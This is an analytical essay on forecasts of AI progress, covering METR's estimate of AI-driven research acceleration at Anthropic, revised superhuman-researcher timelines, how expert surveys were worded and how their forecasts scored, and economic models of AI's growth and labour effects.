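On November 5, 2026, METR published the results of an eleven-week investigation inside Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises the findings. METR's staff held about 15 interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing, headcount and AI use. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though a factor of 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised them. They guessed that AI caused perhaps 80 percent of the current acceleration.

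Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that METR's estimate implied AI progress had sped up by a factor of about 1.7, five months earlier than in the 2025 scenario. Their August model had given less than a 4 percent chance of a speed-up that large by November, even under Kokotajlo's settings, which were the most aggressive. The December 2025 model had later dates largely because it assumed smaller speed-ups of this kind, an assumption that METR's estimate contradicted.

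On November 10 the group forecast that a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027. This is AI that a company would rather rely on alone than employ the best human researchers without AI. Less than three months earlier, Kokotajlo had put the chance of it arriving before 2029 at 50 percent. The group reached the new date in several ways:

- Extending the recent trend in research judgement, with no further acceleration, gave July or September 2027.
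- Extending Anthropic's own figures on how much of its research AI does gave late 2027.
- Extending employees' reports of how much AI speeds them up gave mid-2028.
- Keeping only those runs of the group's model that matched the 1.7 figure gave a median of February 2027.

The agreement among these results is weaker evidence than it seems, because most of them rely on data about one company, Anthropic, and METR's report was the largest single influence on the group. If Anthropic is unusual or its figures are misleading, several of the methods will be wrong together.

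Speeding up AI progress by a given factor requires speeding up researchers by a much larger one, as Ajeya Cotra of METR shows in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026). AI improves through better algorithms and more computing. If algorithms normally supply half the progress and computing grows no faster than before, algorithms must improve three times as fast to double the total. Researchers also need computing to test their ideas. If labour and computing matter equally, tripling research output with the same computing takes nine (3²) times as much labour. Cotra's range is about four to nine before accounting for discoveries getting harder as researchers use up the easy ones, and about ten afterwards, with great uncertainty. Anthropic's staff informally report about 12.

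METR's estimate is the best evidence so far that AI is speeding up AI research substantially, but readers can check little of it. METR states in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help its competitors. The redactions cover METR's reasons for crediting AI with most of the acceleration. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that they also cover the analysis of bottlenecks, where a reader would look for prerequisites that the forecasts have missed.

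The public part rests on Anthropic's index of benchmark scores. Scores have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025, with a 95 percent interval from 1.5 to 2.8, but other reasonable analyses gave 1.1 to 2.9. Including models from all developers gave 1.4. If AI caused 80 percent of that smaller acceleration, its contribution would be about 1.3, the top of the range the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected for the year. A result that a forecaster considered less than 4 percent likely gives reason to doubt the measurement as well as the model.

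Other evidence points to acceleration. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong signs of it in three of four measures in April, but attributed them to reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. METR also thinks factors other than AI influenced the acceleration in late 2025. Mowshowitz was surprised that METR's finding surprised anyone, since six weeks earlier Anthropic had estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times.

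### The condition missing from the headline

The November forecast of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 assumes "no substantial deliberate slowdown". Lifland and his co-authors state this assumption in the text but leave it out of their headline, "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All". Other writers that week were more careful, with Mowshowitz using the word "potential" in a headline and Cotra beginning a subtitle with "if".

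The condition could easily decide whether the forecast comes true. Suppose the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 is 60 percent if nobody slows down, and there is a 20 percent chance that governments or companies slow development enough to delay it past 2027. The overall chance is then 0.8 × 0.6, or 48 percent, which is slightly less likely than not. Lifland and his co-authors are also trying to make the condition fail by calling for an industry-wide pause and an international agreement in the same post. The August dates are similarly conditional on development going as fast as is technically feasible, so they are estimates of when companies could automate coding, which may be earlier than when they do.

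### Is research judgement a separate prerequisite?

Lifland and Jurkovic defined a superhuman coder as a system that carries out experiments but need not decide which ones are worth running. They still expected the first one to have at least the judgement of a median researcher at a leading company. Interconnects' *State of play of AI progress* says one of the key assumptions of *AI 2027* is that very strong coding agents will mature into research agents with a better understanding of experiments. Judgement adds little delay if it improves along with coding, but it could determine when AI research is automated if it improves separately and more slowly.

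METR's investigation at Anthropic gives some indirect evidence that AI still lacks judgement. According to Bot Mutiny, METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training without human help, though researchers reported "signs of life" suggesting that such contributions could come soon. Poor judgement is only one possible reason for the finding.

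The AI Futures Project's model implies that AI's judgement has come further. Lifland and colleagues note that, in the median run among those that matched METR's estimate of 1.7, AI already had the judgement of a median researcher in September 2026. That level comes from fitting the model to METR's estimate, so it is only as reliable as the model and the estimate.

AI does best on tasks whose answers are easy to check. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* estimates that AI's time horizon on software tasks of this kind is about 20 times longer than on METR's tasks. On typical internal work at AI companies, it is two or three times shorter than on METR's. It is hard to check whether an experiment was worth running, since the answer may take months and a great deal of computing. This is a reason to expect AI's research judgement to lag behind its coding.

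METR's estimate could hold even if AI has poor judgement, because people can choose the experiments while AI does most of the rest. But poor judgement limits the speed-up. By Amdahl's formula, if a tenth of researchers' original work stays human and no faster, AI can make them at most ten times as productive. Cotra thinks Anthropic has already reached about that level. For the speed-up to go much higher, AI would have to choose some of the experiments, or running many more experiments would have to make up for choosing them less well. A superhuman AI researcher must, by definition, choose all of its experiments itself, so the forecast for 2027 depends on AI learning to do this well enough to work without people by the end of that year.

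## Surveys of AI experts and how their forecasts scored

The dates in *AI 2027* and its revisions come from a handful of people who publish their reasoning. Surveys collect dates from hundreds or thousands of experts, usually without the reasoning, so readers can't see which prerequisites each expert had in mind. Researchers can learn a little about this by changing a question's wording and seeing how far the answers move. Some survey forecasts are also old enough to score against what happened.

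### Every task or every occupation

The research project AI Impacts has surveyed researchers who publish at leading AI conferences and journals four times since 2016. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, describe the third survey, which 2,778 people answered in late 2023. AI Impacts asked them, in two different ways, when machines would be able to outperform people at everything.

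One group of 1,714 people gave dates for "high-level machine intelligence", which arrives when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Another group of 774 gave dates for "full automation of labor", which arrives when, for any occupation, people could build machines that do it better and more cheaply than human workers. The researchers told both groups to consider feasibility, not adoption, and to ignore work where being human is an advantage, such as serving on a jury. The combined forecasts gave a 50 percent chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2047 and of full automation of labor by 2116.

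These dates are in the wrong order. According to *High-Level Machine Intelligence and Full Automation of Labor*, Katja Grace, who leads the surveys, originally meant "task" to be broad enough to include a whole occupation as one complicated task. Machines that can do every task can then do every occupation too, so the date for tasks should be the same or later, but respondents put it 69 years earlier. The researchers assigned the questions at random, so the two groups should have held similar views. Gaps of more than 60 years had also appeared in 2016 and 2022. As with the forecasters in Istanbul, no individual gave inconsistent answers, but the two groups' answers can't both be right.

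Grace and colleagues don't know the reason. Most of the explanations they consider involve respondents having different prerequisites in mind:

- Only the people asked about tasks were to assume that science would continue without major disruption. The others had to allow for wars and disasters themselves.
- The people asked about occupations had just given dates for truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and had named an occupation they thought would be among the last to become automatable. Going through hard cases may have moved their dates later.
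- Respondents may think of an occupation as including physical work, and of a task as something done at a desk.
- Some may have forecast when employers would actually replace people, despite the instructions.

If the second explanation is right, the obstacles respondents thought of were not always good ones. Ninety-one respondents expected "computer and mathematical" occupations to be among the last to be automated, more than named any other type. AI has since advanced especially fast in programming and mathematics.

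The forecasts also depended on the form of the answer. Half of the respondents estimated how many years it would take for the chance to reach 10, 50 and 90 percent, and the other half estimated the chance within 10, 20 and 40 years. A 50 percent chance of AI that could do every task was 17 years away in the first version and 34 in the second. Grace and colleagues couldn't tell which version was more accurate, so they gave the two equal weight.

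### One date from two questions

In *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, Adamczewski (2024) found that the 2047 date has had far more publicity than the 2116 one. Adamczewski reanalysed the 2023 answers and recommended a single forecast that combines both questions.

| Question | 20% chance by | 50% chance by | 80% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every task, original method | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
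| Every occupation, original method | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
| Both together, Adamczewski's method | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

Adamczewski's recalculation gives 2110 for occupations, where the original paper gives 2116. The date of 2843 comes from averaging probabilities. Forecasts for occupations cluster near zero and near 100 percent, and the respondents near zero keep the average low for centuries. Adamczewski used the median respondent instead, which explains how the combined forecast can reach 80 percent earlier than either of the others. He was confident that the results should show how much experts disagree, moderately confident about combining the two questions, and not at all confident that the median is better than the average.

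The table also allows a rough test of one explanation for the gap, that respondents to both questions held the same views and the dates differ only because the people asked about occupations allowed for disruption. The forecast chance of full automation by 2110 is 80 percent for tasks and 50 percent for occupations, so disruption would need about a 38 percent chance of having prevented it. By 2051 the chances are a little over 50 percent and 20 percent, so disruption would need about a 60 percent chance. Respondents would have had to think a disaster was more likely than not to delay scientific progress by mid-century, so disruption probably explains only part of the gap.

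If the two groups had different conditions in mind, the combined date of 2073 is a compromise between two sets of unstated assumptions. It summarizes the survey more fairly than 2047 does, but it may not be a better forecast. Any single date also hides how widely respondents disagreed. The middle half gave probabilities from 1 to 60 percent for automation by 2048.

Surveys may also include too many researchers who are optimistic about AI, as *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, points out. Sandkühler, Stewart and colleagues, in the peer-reviewed version of *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, checked who had answered and found that most groups responded at similar rates. This check addresses bias from people ignoring the invitation, but it can't show whether people who choose a career in AI expect more of it than others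 would.

AI Impacts repeated the survey in December 2024 and published the results in 2026. The announcement, *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, is subtitled "uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought". But one forecast apparently moved later. In 2023, respondents expected AI to take 27 years, until about 2050, to solve a long-standing mathematical problem such as one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, for each of which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million. By December 2024, the median date was about 2054, according to Todd (2026) in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*.

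### What the 23 percent meant

In mid-2025, the Forecasting Research Institute began surveying AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public for its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). In one early question, panellists read descriptions of slow, moderate and rapid progress by the end of 2030. In the rapid scenario, AI writes novels worthy of a Pulitzer Prize, does years of research in days or weeks, outcompetes any human software engineer and independently develops new cures for cancer. The institute first reported, in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), that the average expert gave this scenario a 23 percent chance.

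That is the probability the panellists gave to the rapid scenario being the best match, which it could be even if some of its four claims were false. The claims have very different prerequisites. AI can outcompete programmers as soon as it is good enough, but a new cancer drug needs years of human trials if it counts as a cure only once doctors have shown that it works. If the four claims were independent and each had an even chance, all four would come true 6 percent of the time, and at least three would come true 31 percent of the time.

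Even the slow scenario was ambitious, with robots that could make coffee and load a dishwasher in some homes. Panellists who expected less progress had no slower option to choose, and this high starting point may have made the faster scenarios seem more likely.

Critics then found a more serious problem. The institute had asked what percentage of LEAP panellists would choose each scenario at the end of 2030, so panellists were predicting one another's answers. Suppose someone gives rapid progress a 10 percent chance, and expects 85 percent of the panel to choose that scenario if it happens and 16 percent if it doesn't. They would answer 0.1 × 85 + 0.9 × 16, or about 23 percent. Someone who gives rapid progress a 30 percent chance, but expects a stricter panel with shares of 70 and 3 percent, would also answer about 23 percent.

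The institute corrected the report, which now says that the average expert expects 23 percent of panellists to choose the rapid scenario. It defended the design because people may disagree in 2030 about which scenario came true, and the panel's vote will at least provide a result to score forecasts against. The corrected figure still doesn't show what the experts believed about AI, though. Some may have given a probability instead of a share, and at least one superforecaster admitted doing so.

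### AGI by 2050, if it comes by 2100

LEAP's eighth survey ran from April 20 to May 11, 2026. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026), the Forecasting Research Institute reported a median date for AGI of 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters.

Both dates assume that most panellists will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Panellists first gave the probability of this, with a median answer of 80 percent, and then gave dates on the assumption that it would happen. The median expert gave AGI a 50 percent chance by 2050 on that assumption, so the overall chance by then is 0.8 × 0.5, or 40 percent. Experts put the 75 percent point at 2065 on the same assumption, so the overall chance reaches 50 percent only in the late 2050s. These figures are rough, because the median answers to the two questions may come from different people. But a headline date of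 2050 leaves out the 20 percent chance that most panellists will not agree this century that AGI exists.

AGI was also defined as something easier to achieve than machines doing every task. The definition required a commercial system that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90 percent of the useful non-physical tasks. The system could cost up to five times as much as human labour. Yet the experts surveyed in 2026 gave a later date for AGI than the researchers surveyed in 2023 gave for machines doing every task, including physical ones. The two groups differ, and LEAP's question requires a majority of the panel to agree that AGI has arrived, which may not happen until some time after it is built.

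The panel's forecasts implied that growth in METR's time horizons would slow sharply. The best AI at the time could do 90-minute tasks 80 percent of the time, and the median expert expected that horizon to reach eight hours by 2030. That takes 2.4 doublings, or one every 18 to 23 months. Kokotajlo and Lifland had just estimated that the horizon was doubling every four to four and a half months.

The median expert forecast 3.4 hours for the end of 2026, and the median superforecaster forecast 3.5. On May 8, three days before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3 hours 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. Panellists had changed their views only a little over the previous nine months. The average expert's rating of how much AI will affect society by 2040 rose from 7.86 to 8.06 on a ten-level scale, and the average superforecaster's rose from 7.50 to 7.89.

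### Scores from the 2022 tournament

The institute can already score some of its older forecasts. According to *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, 80 superforecasters and 89 experts spent four months in 2022 forecasting threats to humanity and trying to persuade one another. They stopped updating their answers on October 31, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

By mid-2025, researchers knew the outcomes of 38 of the 172 questions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities the two groups had assigned to four AI advances that later happened.

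| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

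Multiplying the superforecasters' four probabilities gives a chance of about 1 in 32,000 that all four outcomes would happen, and multiplying the experts' gives about 1 in 500. These figures greatly exaggerate how bad the forecasts were, because multiplying assumes the outcomes are independent, and a better language model tends to score higher on all of these tests.

Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts were almost equally accurate, with no statistically significant difference between them. Individual forecasters also failed to beat two simple methods, predicting no change and extending the current trend. Those methods did well partly because many of the questions were about rare events that didn't happen.

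The same people were much too optimistic about climate technology. Superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, and experts expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Superforecasters expected machines to capture 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, and experts expected 0.60 million, but the actual figure was 0.01 million. Cheap hydrogen requires companies to build factories and find customers, while a record score on a benchmark requires only a good enough model. These results fit the distinction between a technology that works and one in wide use, though two climate questions are not much evidence.

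The institute found almost no correlation between forecasters' scores on the 38 short-term questions and their estimates of the risks humanity faces by 2100, so the scores gave little indication of whose long-range estimates were right.

### Forecasts made in 2025

Benjamin Todd argued in March 2025 that there was a significant chance of AGI by 2030, and joined the LEAP panel that August. In October 2026 he compared the panel's forecasts with events and concluded that almost everyone had expected AI to progress too slowly. Superforecasters and the public were furthest off. Leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic, and developments they expected in six months tended to take six to 18 months.

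| Measure | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics problems | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 | 40% at the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, competitive programming | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Task length at 80% reliability (METR) | Most panellists: 3 hours by the end of 2026. Todd: 6 hours | Just over 3 hours by May 2026 |
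| Share of work tasks that AI assists | Most panellists: 4% at the end of 2025 | 5.7% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |

Todd's forecasts for the first two rows were well above the panel's average, so most panellists missed by more. Revenue was higher than even *AI 2027* projected. In that scenario, the largest AI company earns $38 billion a year in September 2026, while Anthropic was earning about $65 billion. The scenario's other measures had been progressing at about 75 percent of its pace by July, according to Lifland and Kokotajlo.

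The largest forecasting error was in mathematics. AI seems to have solved a Millennium Prize problem in September 2026, 28 years before the median date in the December 2024 survey, although formal validation could take several years. By October it had solved hundreds of other open problems. LEAP's experts came closer in 2025, when they gave a 60 percent chance that AI would substantially help to solve a Millennium Prize problem by 2040. Todd had put the chance of a solution by the end of 2027 at 7 percent. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, was one of the few who expected it. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus had called Schmidt's forecast "pure fantasy".

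Todd is not a neutral judge, since the comparison includes Todd's own forecasts and its conclusion supports an argument Todd had already made in public. But Todd also reports results unfavorable to Todd, including the 7 percent and a revenue forecast of $225 billion for the end of 2026 that may prove too high. The benchmark scores are easy to check.

People who followed AI closely did better on some of the same measures. In *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*, Epoch AI scored forecasts that 421 people had made about a year ahead for the end of 2025. Most worked or studied in AI, and half expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030. Their median forecasts were close on FrontierMath (40 percent against an actual 40.7) and RE-Bench (1.1 against 1.13). They were too optimistic about the coding test SWE-bench Verified (88 percent against 80.9) and too pessimistic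 about the cybersecurity test Cybench (62 percent against 82).

The forecasters did worse on effects outside the laboratory. They underestimated the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, forecasting $16 billion when it reached $30.4 billion. They overestimated how many Americans would name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem, forecasting 2 percent when about 0.6 percent did.

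A high benchmark score doesn't mean that anyone has put AI to use. Epoch AI gives the example of RE-Bench, whose tasks are tidy and provide quick feedback, whereas real AI research can involve millions of lines of code. Todd and most forecasters correctly predicted that AI would not yet have large effects on economic growth or employment.

### Did one cause clear every hurdle?

Forecasters may have underestimated AI because they imagined a separate obstacle to each advance. Reading a long text, reasoning through an Olympiad problem and having an original mathematical idea look like different abilities. If one cause was improving all of them, success at one should have raised the chance of success at the rest. The cause usually proposed is scaling, which means training larger models with more computing and data.

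Todd, for example, expected a large gap in mathematics between solving hard problems that already have answers and finding new insights, but AI crossed it within months. Epoch AI also notes that scores on the five benchmarks in its survey rise together, perhaps because one underlying capability influences them all. In the few dozen explanations that its forecasters wrote, those who underestimated Cybench seemed to dwell on how hard the test was instead of extending the trend. Many also thought AI companies would be reluctant to publish high scores that might suggest their models were dangerous, but that hurdle turned out not to matter much.

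The explanation accounts for less than it first seems to, because most of the questions concerned a single score on a single test, and nobody had to work through a chain of steps. Todd mainly blames misjudging the speed of progress. In early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster progress of the previous year would last, so Todd's forecasts were often halfway between the old trend and the new one, but progress stayed on the new one. Todd also misread the shape of the curve. While scores are low, a rise from 2 to 4 percent represents as much progress as one from 10 to 20, but Todd had treated it more like one from 10 to 12.

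Scaling was one of several drivers of progress. Todd lists four: training on large amounts of text, training on problems with checkable answers, using more computing power to answer each question, and better software for running models as agents. In Grace and colleagues' 2023 survey, researchers estimated how much slower progress would have been over the previous decade with half as much of each of five inputs. They thought a slower fall in the cost of computing would have held progress back most, but that all five inputs mattered substantially. If training on checkable problems produced much of the recent progress, that would explain why forecasts were so far off in mathematics and programming, and would give less reason to expect similar surprises in work that is harder to check.

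Increased spending is another possible reason for the misses. The 2022 forecasters gave their last answers before ChatGPT set off a boom in AI investment, so a forecast that was reasonable at 2022 spending levels could still have been far too low. Companies also train their models to do well on famous benchmarks, so a test can become easier to beat once it is popular enough for a forecasting tournament. Superforecasters may also have relied on their habit of predicting little change, which is often right in politics.

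Long-range forecasts that are too slow can be shown wrong sooner than ones that are too fast. The median date of 2054 for a great mathematical problem already looked far too late in 2026, but nobody can show that a forecast of AGI by 2030 is wrong until 2030 has passed. Early scores for long-range dates will therefore make forecasters look too pessimistic, even if the optimists later turn out to be just as wrong. Questions with a fixed date, such as a benchmark score at the end of 2025, don't have this bias. Most forecasts of that kind in LEAP and the 2022 tournament also underestimated AI, so the pessimism was real, at least over one to three years.

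## Forecasts of AI's economic effects

"AI will transform the economy by 2040" combines a forecast of how capable AI will become with a forecast of how the economy will change if AI becomes that capable. By the chain rule, the probability that both come true is the probability of the capability times the probability of the economic change given that capability.

The forecasts that events have overtaken since 2025 were mostly about AI's capabilities. Readers who now think very capable AI is more likely still need a reason to think it would have large economic effects. A forecast that gives only a date for economic transformation doesn't show whether the forecaster doubts that very capable AI will arrive or that large economic effects would follow.

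### Asking for the two halves separately

Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, asked for both halves. Between October 2025 and February 2026 they surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI experts from companies and policy institutes, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the American public. The survey took eight hours on average. Respondents gave probabilities to three descriptions of what AI could do by the end of 2030, much like those in the LEAP survey:

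- **Slow.** AI can do half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person a day.
- **Moderate.** AI can do almost all freelance software jobs that take five days, and robotaxis can drive wherever people can.
- **Rapid.** AI surpasses people at most mental and physical tasks, and robots can help in any home or factory.

An ability counted only if AI was as cheap and reliable at it as people are today, whether or not anyone had put the ability to use.

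The average economist gave the slow scenario a 39 percent probability, the moderate one 47 percent and the rapid one 14 percent. Respondents then forecast American economic growth, the yearly rise in gross domestic product (GDP), and the labour force participation rate, the share of adults who have a job or are looking for one. They made one set of forecasts based on all their beliefs and another for each scenario, assuming it came true. The table gives the median forecasts for 2050.

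| Group | Growth, overall | Growth, if progress is rapid | Participation, overall | Participation, if progress is rapid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.5% | 58.3% | 55.0% |
| AI experts | 3.0% | 5.3% | 60.0% | 54.0% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 4.0% | 58.2% | 54.6% |
| Public | 2.8% | 4.5% | 60.0% | 57.7% |

Growth averaged 2.4 percent a year from 2021 to 2025, and labor force participation was 62.6 percent in January 2025. The economists therefore expected AI to improve a great deal but growth to change little. They forecast 2.5 percent growth overall for 2030, with 2.0 percent in the slow scenario, 2.6 in the moderate one and 3.3 in the rapid one. Weighting the scenario forecasts by their probabilities gives 2.47 percent, which is consistent with the overall forecast. Even an economist who became certain of rapid progress would raise the overall forecast by less than a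 percentage point.

Karger and colleagues calculate that the American economy would be 25 percent larger in 2050 under the rapid forecast than under the overall forecast, because a difference of a percentage point a year in growth compounds over decades. They attribute roughly half of the fall in labour force participation under rapid progress, or about 10 million jobs, to AI, and most of the rest to ageing and other trends. No group's median forecast came near the 30 percent annual growth that some writers on AI have discussed.

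The economists mostly explained this by slow adoption, citing electricity, cars and personal computers as precedents. The median economist thought that if AI progressed rapidly, it would assist only 24 percent of work hours in 2030, even though by then it would be better than people at most tasks and no more expensive. The economists also mentioned shortages of power and chips, an ageing population and trade wars.

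Only about 3 percent of the invited experts completed the survey, so people with extreme views about AI may be missing from the sample. The survey also showed respondents charts of past growth, and Karger and colleagues think some may have kept their forecasts too close to past trends.

### Which half do experts disagree about?

The economist Tom Cunningham argued in 2025 that forecasters mostly agree about economics and disagree about how good AI will get. Karger and colleagues tested this by breaking down the variation in the economists' forecasts by source. For growth in 2030, nearly 80 percent of the variation came from individual economists' own uncertainty within a scenario, 16 percent from disagreement about growth within the same scenario, and only 0.3 percent from disagreement about which scenario would happen. For participation in 2050, disagreement within the same scenario accounted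 for 40 percent of the variation, and disagreement about which scenario would happen accounted for 0.2 percent.

The method favours this result because it counts disagreement about whether the slow or moderate scenario will happen as disagreement about effects. Respondents gave full ranges only for their overall forecast and for the rapid scenario, so the researchers had to merge the other two, to which economists gave a combined probability of 86 percent. The researchers also had to discard 11 to 21 percent of the economists' answers, depending on the question, because the ranges were inconsistent.

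Still, the slow and moderate forecasts for 2030 differ by only 0.6 points, so separating them would probably not close such a large gap. Results from a second sample are consistent with this. In February 2026, members of the LEAP panel gave rapid progress higher probabilities than these respondents had, but their economic forecasts were nearly the same.

The scenarios, like LEAP's, combine abilities that have different prerequisites. Respondents who departed from the descriptions usually assumed faster progress in mental work and slower progress in robots. The scenarios also stop in 2030. Someone who expects slow progress until then and very fast progress afterwards has to include both in a "slow" forecast for 2050, which narrows the differences between scenarios.

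Each growth forecast combines all the prerequisites that come after AI capability into one number. An economist may forecast 3.3 percent growth because they expect companies to adopt AI slowly, or because they expect AI to leave some essential work undone. The survey collected written reasons but no probability for either condition.

Small differences in these conditions produce large differences in results. Karger and colleagues cite Daron Acemoglu's estimate that AI would add about 0.07 percentage points a year to productivity growth. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel also started from the share of tasks AI can do, but they made different assumptions about adoption and the profitability of automation, and estimated 0.5 to 1.3 points.

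### Output limited by the tasks that remain

Economists often expect AI to have modest economic effects because they expect bottlenecks, in which the work that has not been sped up limits the overall gain, as in Amdahl's law. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, attributes most of the dispute between economists and AI researchers to this idea. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, calls the limiting work "weak links" and observes that a desktop computer has 100 million times more transistors than people had in the 1970s without making its owner 100 million times more productive.

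Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, turn this into a model in which the economy needs every task. As in the earlier formula for AI research, σ measures how easily more of one kind of work makes up for less of another, and they set it at 0.3. If machines did a share s of today's economy in unlimited amounts, with s measured by cost, total output would be multiplied by

(1 / (1 − s))^(σ / (1 − σ))

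About two-thirds of American GDP goes to workers, and Jones and Tonetti assume that half of that pays for mental work, so s is one-third. The formula then gives 1.5^0.43, or 1.19, which means that unlimited free mental work would make the economy only 19 percent larger. Spread over ten years, however, that gain would add about 1.8 percentage points to growth each year, more than the economists expected from rapid progress.

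The calculation also implicitly assumes that the amount of work done on the remaining tasks stays fixed, so people whose jobs machines take over do no other work. If all the displaced workers and equipment moved to the remaining tasks and were as productive there as those already doing them, the exponent would become 1 / (1 − σ), as it was for AI research. The true exponent should lie between these two values.

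| Share of the economy that machines do without limit | Output if displaced workers stay idle | Output if they all move to the remaining work |
|---|---|---|
| 2% (software) | 1.01 times | 1.03 times |
| One-third (mental work) | 1.19 times | 1.78 times |
| 95% | 3.6 times | 72 times |

The assumption hardly matters for software, but it matters more than anything else in the model for near-total automation, because the whole workforce would then be doing the remaining 5% of the work.

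σ matters too. If σ is 0.75, unlimited mental work would multiply output by 3.4 even with the displaced workers idle. Jones and Tonetti give two reasons to think σ is low. Published estimates for capital and labour, which should be higher than σ, mostly fall between 0.3 and 0.7. And the share of business income that pays for computers fell from about 4.3 percent around 2000 to 3.0 percent, although computing power grew enormously. Both reasons rest on past technology, and an AI that could take on any task might be easier to substitute for people than a computer was.

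Jones and Tonetti simulate an economy in which automation produces new ideas, and new ideas produce more automation. Weak links delay faster growth in this model but don't always prevent it. When machines improve at their historical pace across private business, growth reaches only 2.5 percent by 2075. When every industry improves as fast as the computer industry did, growth reaches 13 percent in 2040, according to Jones's slides from May 2026. The March draft gave 9.6 percent for the same year. The results depend on estimates of how many tasks machines have already taken over, which the researchers got by asking ChatGPT.

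In the slower simulation, an economy where people must always do 3 percent of the tasks grows for 75 years almost exactly like one where machines can eventually do everything. If the model is right, growth figures won't show a permanent bottleneck until long after the target dates of most forecasts.

Critics accept the bottlenecks but dispute their timing. Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) forecasts at least 30 percent growth by 2040, because its author expects automation much earlier than Jones does. Davidson and colleagues built a model in which growth can explode despite bottlenecks if automation advances fast enough, according to a summary in *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026). *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) instead argues that people will still have to check what AI does, and that this checking would hold back the rest of the work even if it were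 only 1 percent of the total.

### Jobs as conjunctions of tasks

The same reasoning applies inside a single job. *O-Ring Automation* (Gans and Goldfarb, 2026) models a job as a set of tasks whose qualities multiply, so one task done badly spoils the final product. When a machine takes over one task, the worker has more time for the others.

Suppose a worker spends two hours on each of four tasks, the quality of each task is proportional to the time it gets, and the job's output is the product of the four qualities. If a machine does one task equally well, the other three each get a third more time, and output rises by a factor of (4/3)^3, or about 2.4. The machine could even do its task a little less than half as well as the worker without reducing output. Quality rarely rises in proportion to time, so the gain in a real job would be smaller, but the worker still becomes more valuable until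 the machine can do the last task too. Gans and Goldfarb conclude that indices which add up the tasks AI can do in each occupation overstate how many people will lose their jobs, and radiologists are the familiar example.

A job is fully automated only if machines can do all of its core tasks. By the chain rule, the probability of this is the product of each task's probability given that machines can do the previous ones. *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* (2026) uses the simplest version, in which machines can do a share β of all tasks and a job with τ core tasks is fully automated with probability β^τ. If machines can do 90 percent of tasks, the probability is 81 percent for a job with two core tasks and 35 percent for a job with ten. This assumes the tasks are independent, but an AI that can do nine of an accountant's tasks can probably do the tenth. The true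 figure for jobs with many tasks should therefore be higher, up to a limit of 90 percent.

Imas argues in *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?* that reliable self-driving would threaten lorry drivers' whole job because it consists mainly of one task, even though the usual indices rate their exposure to AI as low. Management consultants have high exposure, but their job consists of seven or eight tasks that depend on each other. Employers also gain more from automating a job's last remaining task than its first, because only then can they stop paying the wage. Whether workers made more productive by AI keep their jobs also depends on whether customers buy much more when prices fall.

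### Invention, application and adoption

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made a broader case for slow effects in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They separate the invention of AI methods, the building of useful applications, and adoption by people and organisations. Each moves at its own speed, and progress in one doesn't guarantee progress in the next. Benchmark scores mostly measure progress in methods. For example, a hospital tool for predicting sepsis looked accurate when its maker tested it but missed two-thirds of cases in real use.

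Narayanan and Kapoor argue that adoption is the slowest step because organisations have to change how they work. Factory owners gained little by replacing a steam engine with an electric motor. The large gains came decades later, when they rearranged their factories around many small motors. AT&T took nearly a century to automate the connecting of telephone calls because operators were central to its network and its way of working. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore expect AI to transform the economy over decades, even if its methods improve quickly.

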